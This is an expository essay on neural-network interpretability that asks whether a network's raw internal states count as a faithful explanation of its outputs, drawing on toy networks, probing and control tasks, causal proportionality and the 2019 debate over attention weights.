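# Can a neural network's internal representations serve as its explanation?

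## What would it mean for a network to be its own explanation?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Programmers decide how many units there are and which connect to which. Training then sets the strengths of the connections by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are close to the ones the programmers want. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and for a large network nobody knows them. Interpretability is the field that tries to find them out, and most of its work adds something to the network, such as a tool that highlights parts of the input or a second model that turns the first one's internal numbers into words.

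One can also argue that a network needs no separate explanation. The numbers it computes between input and output are what produced the output, so the network already contains a complete and correct account of why it gave that answer. Whether this settles the question depends on what one wants from an explanation, which is easier to judge by looking at an actual network.

### One input through a small network

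In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network small enough to follow by hand. It has six input units, each of which is 0 or 1, and one output unit that should turn on when the six digits read the same in both directions. Two hidden units lie between the inputs and the output. The task does not specify what these hidden units should do, so they learn their role during training.

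Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of the connection it arrives on, sums the products, adds a constant called its bias, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1 to give its activation. Units that compute at the same stage form a layer. After 1,425 training sweeps through all 64 possible inputs, the weights from the six inputs to the first hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The second hidden unit had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed.

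The input 1 0 1 1 0 1 is symmetrical. The first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and the second also receives 0. Both have a negative bias, so they stay off, and the output unit comes on because it has a positive bias of 6.4. Changing the fourth digit gives 1 0 1 0 0 1. The first hidden unit now receives 7.2 and comes on almost fully, while the second receives −7.1 and stays off. Each hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −8.8, so the output unit's total is about 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4, which squashes to about 0.08. The network has classed the input as asymmetrical, and the only values it computed between input and output were the two hidden activations, roughly (1, 0).

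A second network in the same paper has hidden units that look more like concepts. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship (Colin, has-aunt), it had to produce the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs didn't indicate who was Italian or who was a grandparent. Yet after training, one of the six hidden units that received the person input separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Of the 104 facts, the researchers held back four from training, and the network got those right too.

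Hidden units are not always this easy to interpret. In this case, training included shrinking every weight by 0.2 percent after each change to make the weights easier to interpret. 3Blue1Brown, which publishes animated mathematics lessons, describes a network for recognising handwritten digits whose layers were meant to detect small edges first and then the parts that make up a digit. The network did well on images outside its training data, but its layers had not learned to detect those edges or parts.

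In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activations between input and output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, contrasts this with the usage in the philosophy of cognitive science, from which she draws three conditions. The pattern must bear information about some property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Standards vary widely between fields. The loosest one that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and usability* counts a person's heart rate as a representation of how excited the person is. A workable middle course is to call a pattern of activations an internal representation when somebody takes it to stand for something, such as a person's generation, whether or not they are right.

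Two tools help to find out. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. An intervention is a change that researchers make to an activation to see what happens to the output. The symmetry detector shows why researchers need both. Suppose a probe reads the two hidden activations and predicts, for lopsided inputs, which half has the larger weighted sum. It will always be right, because the first hidden unit comes on in one case and the second in the other. But both units connect to the output with the same weight, so swapping their activations leaves the output unchanged. The network therefore doesn't use the information the probe found. Setting the active unit to zero does change the output, because it leaves the output unit with only its bias of 6.4, and the network then classifies a lopsided input as symmetrical.

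Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate the limits of probes with an analogy. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accordingly separates the claim that a network forms a representation from the claim that the network uses that representation. A probe alone can support only the first claim.

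### Doing nothing, and what it costs

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), by the DeepMind researchers Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, briefly states the idea that a network is its own explanation. They list it first among the existing ways of explaining a network, under the heading "Do nothing". Ordinary deep learning, they write, takes the learned internal representations at face value, which amounts to using the base system (the network that does the actual job) as a model of itself. The paper spends only a few sentences on this before proposing a way to train an agent to report its beliefs and act on the reports, so doing nothing serves more as a baseline than as a thesis anyone defends. The discussion is still useful because they judge doing nothing by the same five requirements as its rivals.

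They want an explanation system to be grounded, flexible, minimally interfering, scalable and faithful. These are mostly demands on the method that generates explanations, and some are practical. Minimal interference means that the method should disturb the network's training and operation as little as possible, because they think engineers are very unlikely to adopt anything that hurts performance. Scalability means that the method applies easily to a network of any size. Doing nothing meets both demands, since a method with no steps has no side effects and takes no longer on a big network than on a small one, but meeting them this way is very little evidence in its favour.

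Faithfulness is the most important criterion that doing nothing meets. A faithful explanation accurately describes the underlying system, and the gold standard for Roy and colleagues is a causal model, which people can check by intervening on it. They count doing nothing as faithful because the internal representations cause the output. For example, in the symmetry detector, the pair (1, 0) turned the output off, and zeroing the active unit turned it back on. Roy and colleagues consider faithfulness possibly the hardest of the five criteria to achieve, but doing nothing meets it without any extra work.

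Doing nothing gives up grounding and flexibility entirely. A grounded explanation uses terms its readers already understand, and (1, 0) is not such a term. People know what it stands for only because Rumelhart and colleagues studied the weights and wrote down what they found, and doing nothing leaves out that translation. A flexible method can put its explanations in many forms, such as categories, graphs or text, and ideally works for any kind of input and any architecture. Raw activations come only in the form that training produced.

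Some writers would reject a network as its own explanation because people can't understand it. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms humans can understand. Doing nothing to the network does not meet that definition. Millière and Buckner observe that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but that the function on its own would be useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a given context. Neither point is an argument against the network's faithfulness as an explanation. Both assume that an explanation has to explain something to somebody, which a defender of doing nothing would have to deny or find a way around.

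### The alternatives

The other approaches that Roy and colleagues consider have different drawbacks. Attribution methods score parts of the input, or training examples, by how much they contributed to the output. Structured networks are designed so that their intermediate steps take a chosen form, such as a layer whose units must each predict a named concept. In mechanistic dissection, researchers train the network without such constraints and then analyze its pieces to work out what they do. Decoders are tools trained to translate the network's internal "private language" into something people can read; a probe is a simple decoder.

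| Approach | Grounded | Flexible | Minimally interfering | Scalable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Attribution methods | no verdict | no | yes | yes, except those that aim for faithfulness | some are not; others only locally |
| Structured networks | yes | limited | no | limited | yes |
| Mechanistic dissection | very hard | very hard | yes | no | in the best case |
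| Decoders | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The entries summarize a page of argument from 2022. The paper's experiments did not compare these methods with each other, only the paper's own method with two kinds of decoder. The judgment about the scalability of dissection is the most likely to be out of date. It was based on the many hours people spent explaining a handful of neurons or circuits in a single network, and by 2024 Millière and Buckner cited promising early attempts to automate such work for large language models.

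A network's raw states are faithful, but nobody can read them. A decoder applied to them has everything an explanation needs except faithfulness, because it reports what is present in the activations. The probe on the symmetry detector shows that the output may not depend on what is reported. Structured networks avoid this problem because their readable steps lie on the path to the output. But someone has to know in advance which steps to impose, and according to Roy and colleagues, the representations that serve performance best are often at odds with the ones that would serve explanation.

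### Vehicle and content

To say that a network serves as its own explanation, we need to specify what is faithful to what. It helps to distinguish, as philosophers of mind do, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, illustrates this with a map: the lines on the paper are the vehicle, and the territory is the content. In a neural network, the vehicle is a pattern of activations, and the content is whatever that pattern is about, such as a dog's head or a person's generation. Researchers conflate the two more often than one might expect. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a direction in a model's activation space and sometimes a thing in the input, like the Golden Gate Bridge.

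Only a representation's vehicle, such as a unit's activation, causes the output. In the symmetry detector, the output unit receives an activation of about 1 multiplied by a weight of −8.8, not a fact about symmetry. Roy and colleagues call the internal representations faithful because they cause the output. That reason applies to the vehicles, and it does not show that any particular interpretation of them is correct.

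It is also hard to establish what an internal state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state activates at the sight of a dog and also, in poor light, at the sight of a horse. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never be wrong. Correlation can't settle which, because the state correlates with both. The first hidden unit of the symmetry detector raises a similar problem, since it activates for 28 of the 56 lopsided inputs. It might represent lopsidedness and miss half the cases, or represent one half of the input outweighing the other, or represent nothing by itself, with only the pair of units representing anything. The arithmetic is the same on all three readings, so choosing among them takes interpretation and argument.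 Landau and Keren favour looking at what later parts of a system do with a state. By that test the third reading is the best supported, because the output unit responds to the two activations in the same way.

Two questions about taking representations at face value therefore remain open. One is in what sense they are faithful. Roy and colleagues distinguish a weak sense, in which a report agrees with how the system behaves, from a strong sense, in which changing the report would change the behaviour to match. Changing a raw activation can change the behaviour, but nobody can say whether the new behaviour matches the activation until they have said what the activation is about.

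Whether a network's internal representations can serve as its explanation also depends on who can read them. Baker and colleagues stress that a usable format is always usable for some particular reader, just as an encrypted file represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. Training fits the later layers of a network to the earlier ones, so the next layer can use activations that mean nothing to the person who asked for the explanation.

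## Why would internal representations be faithful by default?

Spelled out, the reason that Roy and colleagues give for calling a network's raw states faithful runs like this.

1. A network computes its output from its internal states.
2. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output.
3. So a network's internal states are a faithful explanation of its output.

The premises need only small repairs. The bigger problem is that the conclusion holds for all the states together but does not follow for any individual state. This is easiest to see in a network with three hidden units.

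### Three hidden units

The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2. Its units only multiply and add, with no biases and no squashing:

- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 − x2
- h3 = 5·x2
- y = h1 + h2 + 0·h3

The output y simplifies to 2·x1 because the x2 in h1 and the −x2 in h2 cancel. For the input (1, 1), the hidden states are (2, 0, 5) and the output is 2. The table also shows two other inputs and some interventions on the hidden units.

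| Input | Intervention | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | none | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | set h3 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | set h2 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | set h1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | none | 4 | −2 | 15 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | none | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | set h2 to 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Premise 1 is true of this network if "internal states" covers both the activations and the weights that act on them, because the output depends on both. The network's output weights of 1, 1 and 0 turn the activations (2, 0, 5) into 2, but output weights of 1, 1 and 1 would turn them into 7. A defender of the argument can easily accept this broader definition, since anyone who can read off the activations usually has the weights too.

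The full record therefore leaves nothing out, but its individual values can mislead. The largest value, h3, has no effect on the output, which is still 2 whether h3 is set to 0 or to 500. Setting h2 to 0 changes the output from 6 to 4 for (3, 1), but h2 looks idle for (1, 1) because its value there is already 0. For (1, 1), h1 equals the output, but the network isn't simply copying it, since for (1, 3) h1 is 4 and the output is still 2.

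The input x2 is the most instructive case. Going from (1, 1) to (1, 3) changes all three hidden units and leaves the output alone. It is true that h1 depends on x2, and true that y depends on h1, but y does not depend on x2, because whatever x2 adds through h1 it takes away again through h2. Someone who traced the connections one at a time would list x2 among the causes of the output and be wrong. (A probe would still recover x2 perfectly, from h3 alone.)

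So a network's states can be faithful as a whole without each one being faithful. Together they can produce the output even if some of them contributed nothing to it. This matters because nobody reads a large network's states as a whole. People pick out the strongest unit, or one whose behaviour they recognise, and the argument gives them no reason to believe that unit helped produce the output.

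### What counts as faithful

Premise 2 looks like a definition everybody would accept, and it is close to the one in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). There, a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, whereas a plausible one convinces people. But Jacovi and Goldberg find no agreement on what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. They instead identify a few assumptions behind other researchers' tests of faithfulness. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of two models that make the same decisions.

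Raw states fail that standard. A second network with a single hidden unit, h = x1, and output 2·h agrees with the three-unit network on every input. Yet for (1, 1) its hidden state is 1, while the three-unit network's is (2, 0, 5). Taking both networks at face value therefore gives two explanations of identical behaviour. The sensible response is to drop the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without defending. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite view, that two models can behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms. Still, whether representations are faithful by default evidently depends on which definition of faithfulness one picks.

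*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the definition of faithfulness that best suits this argument. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match as well. Explanatory faithfulness depends on how closely the activations the explanation gives for each layer match the model's own, over some set of inputs. The rule "double x1" is perfectly behaviourally faithful to the three-unit network but gives no values for h1, h2 or h3. The network's own states match themselves exactly, so they are perfectly faithful in both senses.

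Ayonrinde and Jaburi also come closest to supporting the argument. They hold that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its behaviour, which they call ur-explanations, and that the job of interpretability is to extract them. But an ur-explanation is more than a list of numbers. It is an idealised account of the network's computations over its learned representations. They call the list the "straightforward explanation", which is a complete trace of the computation on one input. Such a trace is always available and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. But they don't think it is typically a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

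*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a rival definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, whether or not it describes the model's internal steps. Activations alone do badly by this definition. An observer who sees the activations (2, 0, 5) beside the answer 2, and has to guess the answer for the input (1, 2), might well suppose that the large third number matters and expect the output to change. If the observer also has the weights, they can work out the right answer, but only by doing the network's arithmetic.

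The argument also has a small gap between its premises and its conclusion. Premise 2 requires a description of what produced the output, but the states are what produced it, not a description. Similarly, a snapped fan belt causes a breakdown, but the explanation is the statement that the belt snapped. The gap closes if the explanation is instead a record of the states, listing that unit one had the value 2, unit two had 0, and so on. This record is accurate, but only about the vehicles (the states themselves) and not about their content (what they represent).

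An accurate description of a network can still be inaccurate about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares a model whose internals mirror the phenomenon it predicts with one whose internals do not. Both models can be perfectly reliable, and a description of either can be perfectly faithful, but only the description of the first is true of the phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They argue that the success of networks on new data would be a miracle if their representations did not at least roughly correspond to things in the world. This argument supports optimism about successful networks in general, but it is a weak reason to believe anything about a particular unit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grant that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on sets of faulty heuristics.

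### Explanations from a second model

Raw states look much better than the usual alternative, a second model that explains the first. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

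Her other complaint is more fundamental, because it applies even when the agreement is nearly perfect. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS may not have depended on race except through those correlations.

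The three-unit network has the same weakness. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every collected example. The rule "double x2" then matches the network's output every time, even though x2 has no effect on that output. The error appears only when the inputs differ. For (1, 3), the rule gives 6 and the network gives 2.

Text explanations are even more at risk of being unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate generator learns to write explanations from examples written by people. This training rewards text that sounds like a person's explanation, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They imagine a judge who relies on such an explanation when deciding about a defendant, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

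Internal states cannot go wrong in these ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work to argue that a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after the model's weights are randomised. Raw states pass this test. For example, randomising the weights of the three-unit network changes (2, 0, 5) to something else.

But raw states pass because no experiment could show that the network's states differ from themselves. The same paper argues that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and Lee and colleagues likewise want interpretability claims that a targeted test could prove wrong. An experiment can refute the claim "The output depends on h3", and in this network one intervention does. Raw states are therefore faithful in a different sense from an explanation that has survived a test, and we should not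 place the same confidence in them.

### The complete-copy objection

One could argue that an explanation that perfectly matches the network explains nothing. Rudin comes close to saying this when she writes that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model, so nobody would need both. She is arguing against using a second model to explain the first, and for models simple enough to understand directly. But a network offered as its own explanation also fits her description, because it is perfectly faithful and adds nothing.

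In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) describe two conflicting goals. Interpretability means describing a system's internals simply enough for a person to understand, and completeness means describing its operation accurately. They note that revealing all of a neural network's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation. Their example is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A printout of all of these would be complete but useless for understanding the network.

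A complete copy of a network doesn't separate what made a difference to the output from what was merely present, even when the network is small enough to read every number. In the three-unit network, the record for (1, 1) lists x2, h1, h2 and h3 alongside x1, without marking x1 as the only input that matters. A reader has to do some algebra or try some interventions to find that out.

### Red or scarlet

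Philosophers of causation call the missing ingredient proportionality. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet. As the philosopher James Woodward explains in *Proportionality* (2021), "scarlet" is too specific, since it fails to convey that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Coloured" is too general, since she would not have pecked at a target of another colour.

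Yablo makes the requirement precise in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. One candidate cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A proportional cause screens off any larger whole it is part of, and none of its parts screens it off. Parts include logical parts, so being red is part of being scarlet. Redness screens off scarletness because a crimson target would also have been pecked.

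One candidate cause of the output 2 is the full hidden state (2, 0, 5), in which h1 and h2 add up to 2. If they had added up to 2 in some other way, as in the state (7, −5, 0), the output would still have been 2, so the sum screens off the full state. Citing the full state is like citing scarlet, because it includes detail that makes no difference to the output. In a network with billions of activations, it would include far more.

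How damaging this is depends on whether a causal claim must be proportional to be true, or whether proportionality is only a virtue that some true claims have. Woodward discusses an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober that supports the second view. Suppose a function outputs 6 for both 3 and 22. An input of 3 isn't necessary for the output 6, but when the input is 3, it would be odd to deny that it produced the 6. Similarly, in the toy network, (2, 0, 5) and (4, −2, 15) both lead to 2. Woodward accepts the objection and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his account, a claim that omits some dependencies can still be true, unlike one that asserts a dependency that doesn't exist.

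Premise 2 still holds on this weaker reading, which seems to be the right one. A list of activations is a true causal statement, but it omits a great deal, such as which other states would have led to the same output. Adding the weights supplies all of this, at least implicitly, but then there is more detail than needed. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, calls lower-level detail conditionally irrelevant if it makes no further difference once the higher-level facts are given. For example, given the sum of h1 and h2, the three separate values make no further difference to y.

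But proportionality doesn't settle how much detail to keep. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that accounts like Woodward's lead to explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are virtually vacuous. The toy network partly supports her objection. The perfectly proportional cause among the hidden states is that h1 and h2 summed to 2, but that sum is the output, so citing it comes close to saying that the output was 2 because it was 2. "Because x1 was 1" is equally proportional and much more useful, since it names something one could have changed beforehand.

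### What a causal record is good for

A defender of raw states can reply that explanation depends partly on what one can do with it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes explaining an outcome to involve identifying what made a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and giving some control over it. A record of activations and weights is good for the last two. One can use it to work out that the output would have been 8 if x1 had been 4, and that setting h1 to 10 would give an output of 10 from the input (1, 1). One can also eventually identify what made a difference by changing one thing at a time and recording the results.

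The record also makes other explanations testable. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) concede that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and that these facts don't give people an understanding of its behaviour. They add that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Researchers can therefore test a claim about how a network works more strictly than almost any other claim about a complex system.

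This is a good answer to the charge that a complete copy explains nothing, but a weaker defence of stopping there. Using the record to predict the output for a new input means running the network on that input. Each run gives the output for one input and doesn't cover those nobody has thought to try, whereas the rule "double x1" covers every input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a less trivial example, a small network with thirteen variables that they show implements a circuit with seven. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two answers agree. It has no counterpart for an entire layer of the network, yet interventions on the circuit have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. An explanation can thus leave out much of the detail and still be faithful. The complete record of the network's states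 makes it possible to confirm this, which suggests that raw states are better thought of as evidence for an explanation than as the explanation itself.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Most explanations of real networks will not fit so exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". An interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match what the model does. They think it is unproductive to keep proving this about one method after another. They ask for a graded notion of faithfulness that lets researchers say when a method is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs.

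This reasoning doesn't apply to raw states, because they lose no information, but it does apply to any claim about what the states show. "The network relies mostly on x2, since h3 is the largest value" is such a claim, and it is false for every input. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point against Rudin, who holds that inherently interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. They argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable must be verified by the same tests as any other. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that sets how much weight each word gets. Some researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation in themselves, until later experiments cast doubt on this.

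Researchers can measure faithfulness with interchange interventions. They run a network on one input, replace an internal value with the value it takes for a second input, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Millière and Buckner describe faithfulness as the proportion of these swaps that have the predicted effect, with 100 percent meaning that the explanation is an exact simplification of the network.

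Suppose someone proposes that h1 carries the value 2·x1 and that the output is read directly from h1. If each input is 0 or 1, there are four possible inputs and sixteen ordered pairs of them. Replacing h1's value on the first input with its value on the second should always give twice the second input's x1, but it does so for only 6 of the 16 pairs. Replacing h1 and h2 together works for all 16, so the claim that the two units jointly carry 2·x1 is exactly right. h3, which does nothing, scores 8 out of 16. It beats h1 because both inputs have the same x1 in half of the pairs, so the output should stay the same, and swapping an idle unit never changes it. If we count only the eight pairs in which x1 differs, h1 scores 2 out of 8 and h3 scores 0.

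So the choice of which pairs to count reversed the ranking of two false explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this as a general problem. It breaks any measure of faithfulness into a choice of comparisons, a way of scoring each one, and a way of combining the scores, and it shows that any two of three criteria can give different answers about which explanation is more faithful.

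Swapping all three hidden units together also succeeds for 16 pairs out of 16, on either way of counting. The complete state therefore ties with the pair h1 and h2, and scores of this kind can't be used to detect that the complete state contains an idle unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a complete explanation may contain redundant variables, and that a minimal one may omit variables that matter only for rare inputs. In the toy network, h3 can be dropped safely because its weight is exactly zero. If the weight were 0.001, dropping h3 would be harmless for the input (1, 1) but a serious mistake for (1, 1000), where h3 would add 5 to an output of 2.

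## Does the network use the information its representations contain?

Attention weights are the one kind of internal state that many researchers accepted as an explanation without testing whether it was one. They lie on the path from input to output, and unlike most activations they are easy to read, with one number per word and all the numbers adding up to 1. Researchers shaded the heavily weighted words in a text and presented those words as the reason for the model's answer. In 2019 several groups tested whether they were.

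The models in these tests classify texts, for instance as favourable or unfavourable film reviews. An encoder turns each word into a list of activations, the word's hidden state. The attention layer gives every hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplies each state by its weight and adds up the results. The last layer computes the answer from this sum alone. Most of the encoders are recurrent and process the text word by word in both directions, carrying information from one word to the next. The hidden state at the word "waste" therefore also contains traces of the words around it. In the extreme case where every word had the same hidden state, changing the weights would not change the sum.

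### Shuffling the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

To check whether attention agreed with other measures of a word's importance, they also ranked the words by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input) and by how much the output changed when each word was left out. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. With a much simpler encoder, which processes each word separately, τ for the film reviews rose to 0.65. This suggests that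 the agreement was low mainly because the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words.

To test whether different attention weights would change the output, the researchers shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had put most of its weight on "waste". The search found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same output, and random shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Such cases were common. The clearest exception was a task of detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where a few words indicate the diagnosis and shuffling the weights changed the positive predictions a lot.

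In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank hidden states by their effect on the output, not how hidden states relate to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the last layer. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But for 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification.

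They then removed hidden states in ranked order, highest first, until the classification changed. A good ranking should require few removals. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that attention weights are informative until the encoder has mixed information from different words.

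### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the input, using parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace instead replaced the weights for each text separately, so they never showed that any one network would produce those weights. The average film review in their data also has 179 words, and a search that can adjust 179 weights to match a single output will nearly always find an alternative set that works.

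Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by making all the attention weights equal and retraining the networks. The F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey posts. They dropped both tasks because the networks did almost as well without learned attention, which made the tasks poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions.

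Next they trained complete rival networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked to some extent. On film reviews a rival scored 0.906, as good as the original, with clearly different attention, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had obtained by pasting. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival's. So the original weights do pick out words that are informative by themselves. (On one of the four datasets, about types of anaemia, the rival's weights did just as well.)

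Despite these results, attention weights very likely play a part in producing the output, because the last layer receives only the weighted sum. These weights led to the answer even if others would have led to the same one, just as several hidden states of the three-unit network led to an output of 2. The results do weaken the inference people drew, that the model rejected the film because of the word "waste". To draw it, they picked one weight out of 179 and treated a hidden state as if it were a word. Serrano and Smith's comparison is probably the most damaging evidence against this inference. They put both rankings through the same edits, so the objection about pasted weights doesn't explain why gradients did better.

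The debate over whether attention explains a model's output was never settled. *Order in the Court* (2021), an early comparison of explanation methods, lists fixes that the criticism inspired, such as training attention to concentrate on fewer words. It also repeats other researchers' question of why the faithfulness of attention matters when methods built to score inputs already exist. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention helps people understand a model and concluded that it can't serve as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work finding that the answer depends heavily on the task. Most of the original evidence comes from recurrent networks with one or two attention layers, whereas current language models have many layers, each with many sets of attention weights. Millière and Buckner consider pictures of attention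 patterns in these newer models thoroughly insufficient for strong conclusions about how information flows.

### Decodable but unused

Most activations have no obvious interpretation, even a rough one, so researchers rely on probes to find what information they contain. But a network may not use the information a probe finds, as the symmetry detector showed. The probe may even have learned the task itself rather than found information in the activations.

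In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this last possibility. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might get label 17 wherever it occurs. ELMo cannot have learned labels made up after it was trained, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on the random ones. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones.

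They call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. It is 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one, even though the two probes do about equally well on the real labels. Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the network. A linear probe does slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may do better on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to identify each word.

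*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as the standard baseline for probes, and researchers adapt them to test for the shortcuts they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a worked solution will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform it.

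But a control task only tests the probe. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks carry information they have no use for. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they kept only pairs with every main verb in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. For one network, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was right 82.9 percent of the time for the same kind of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

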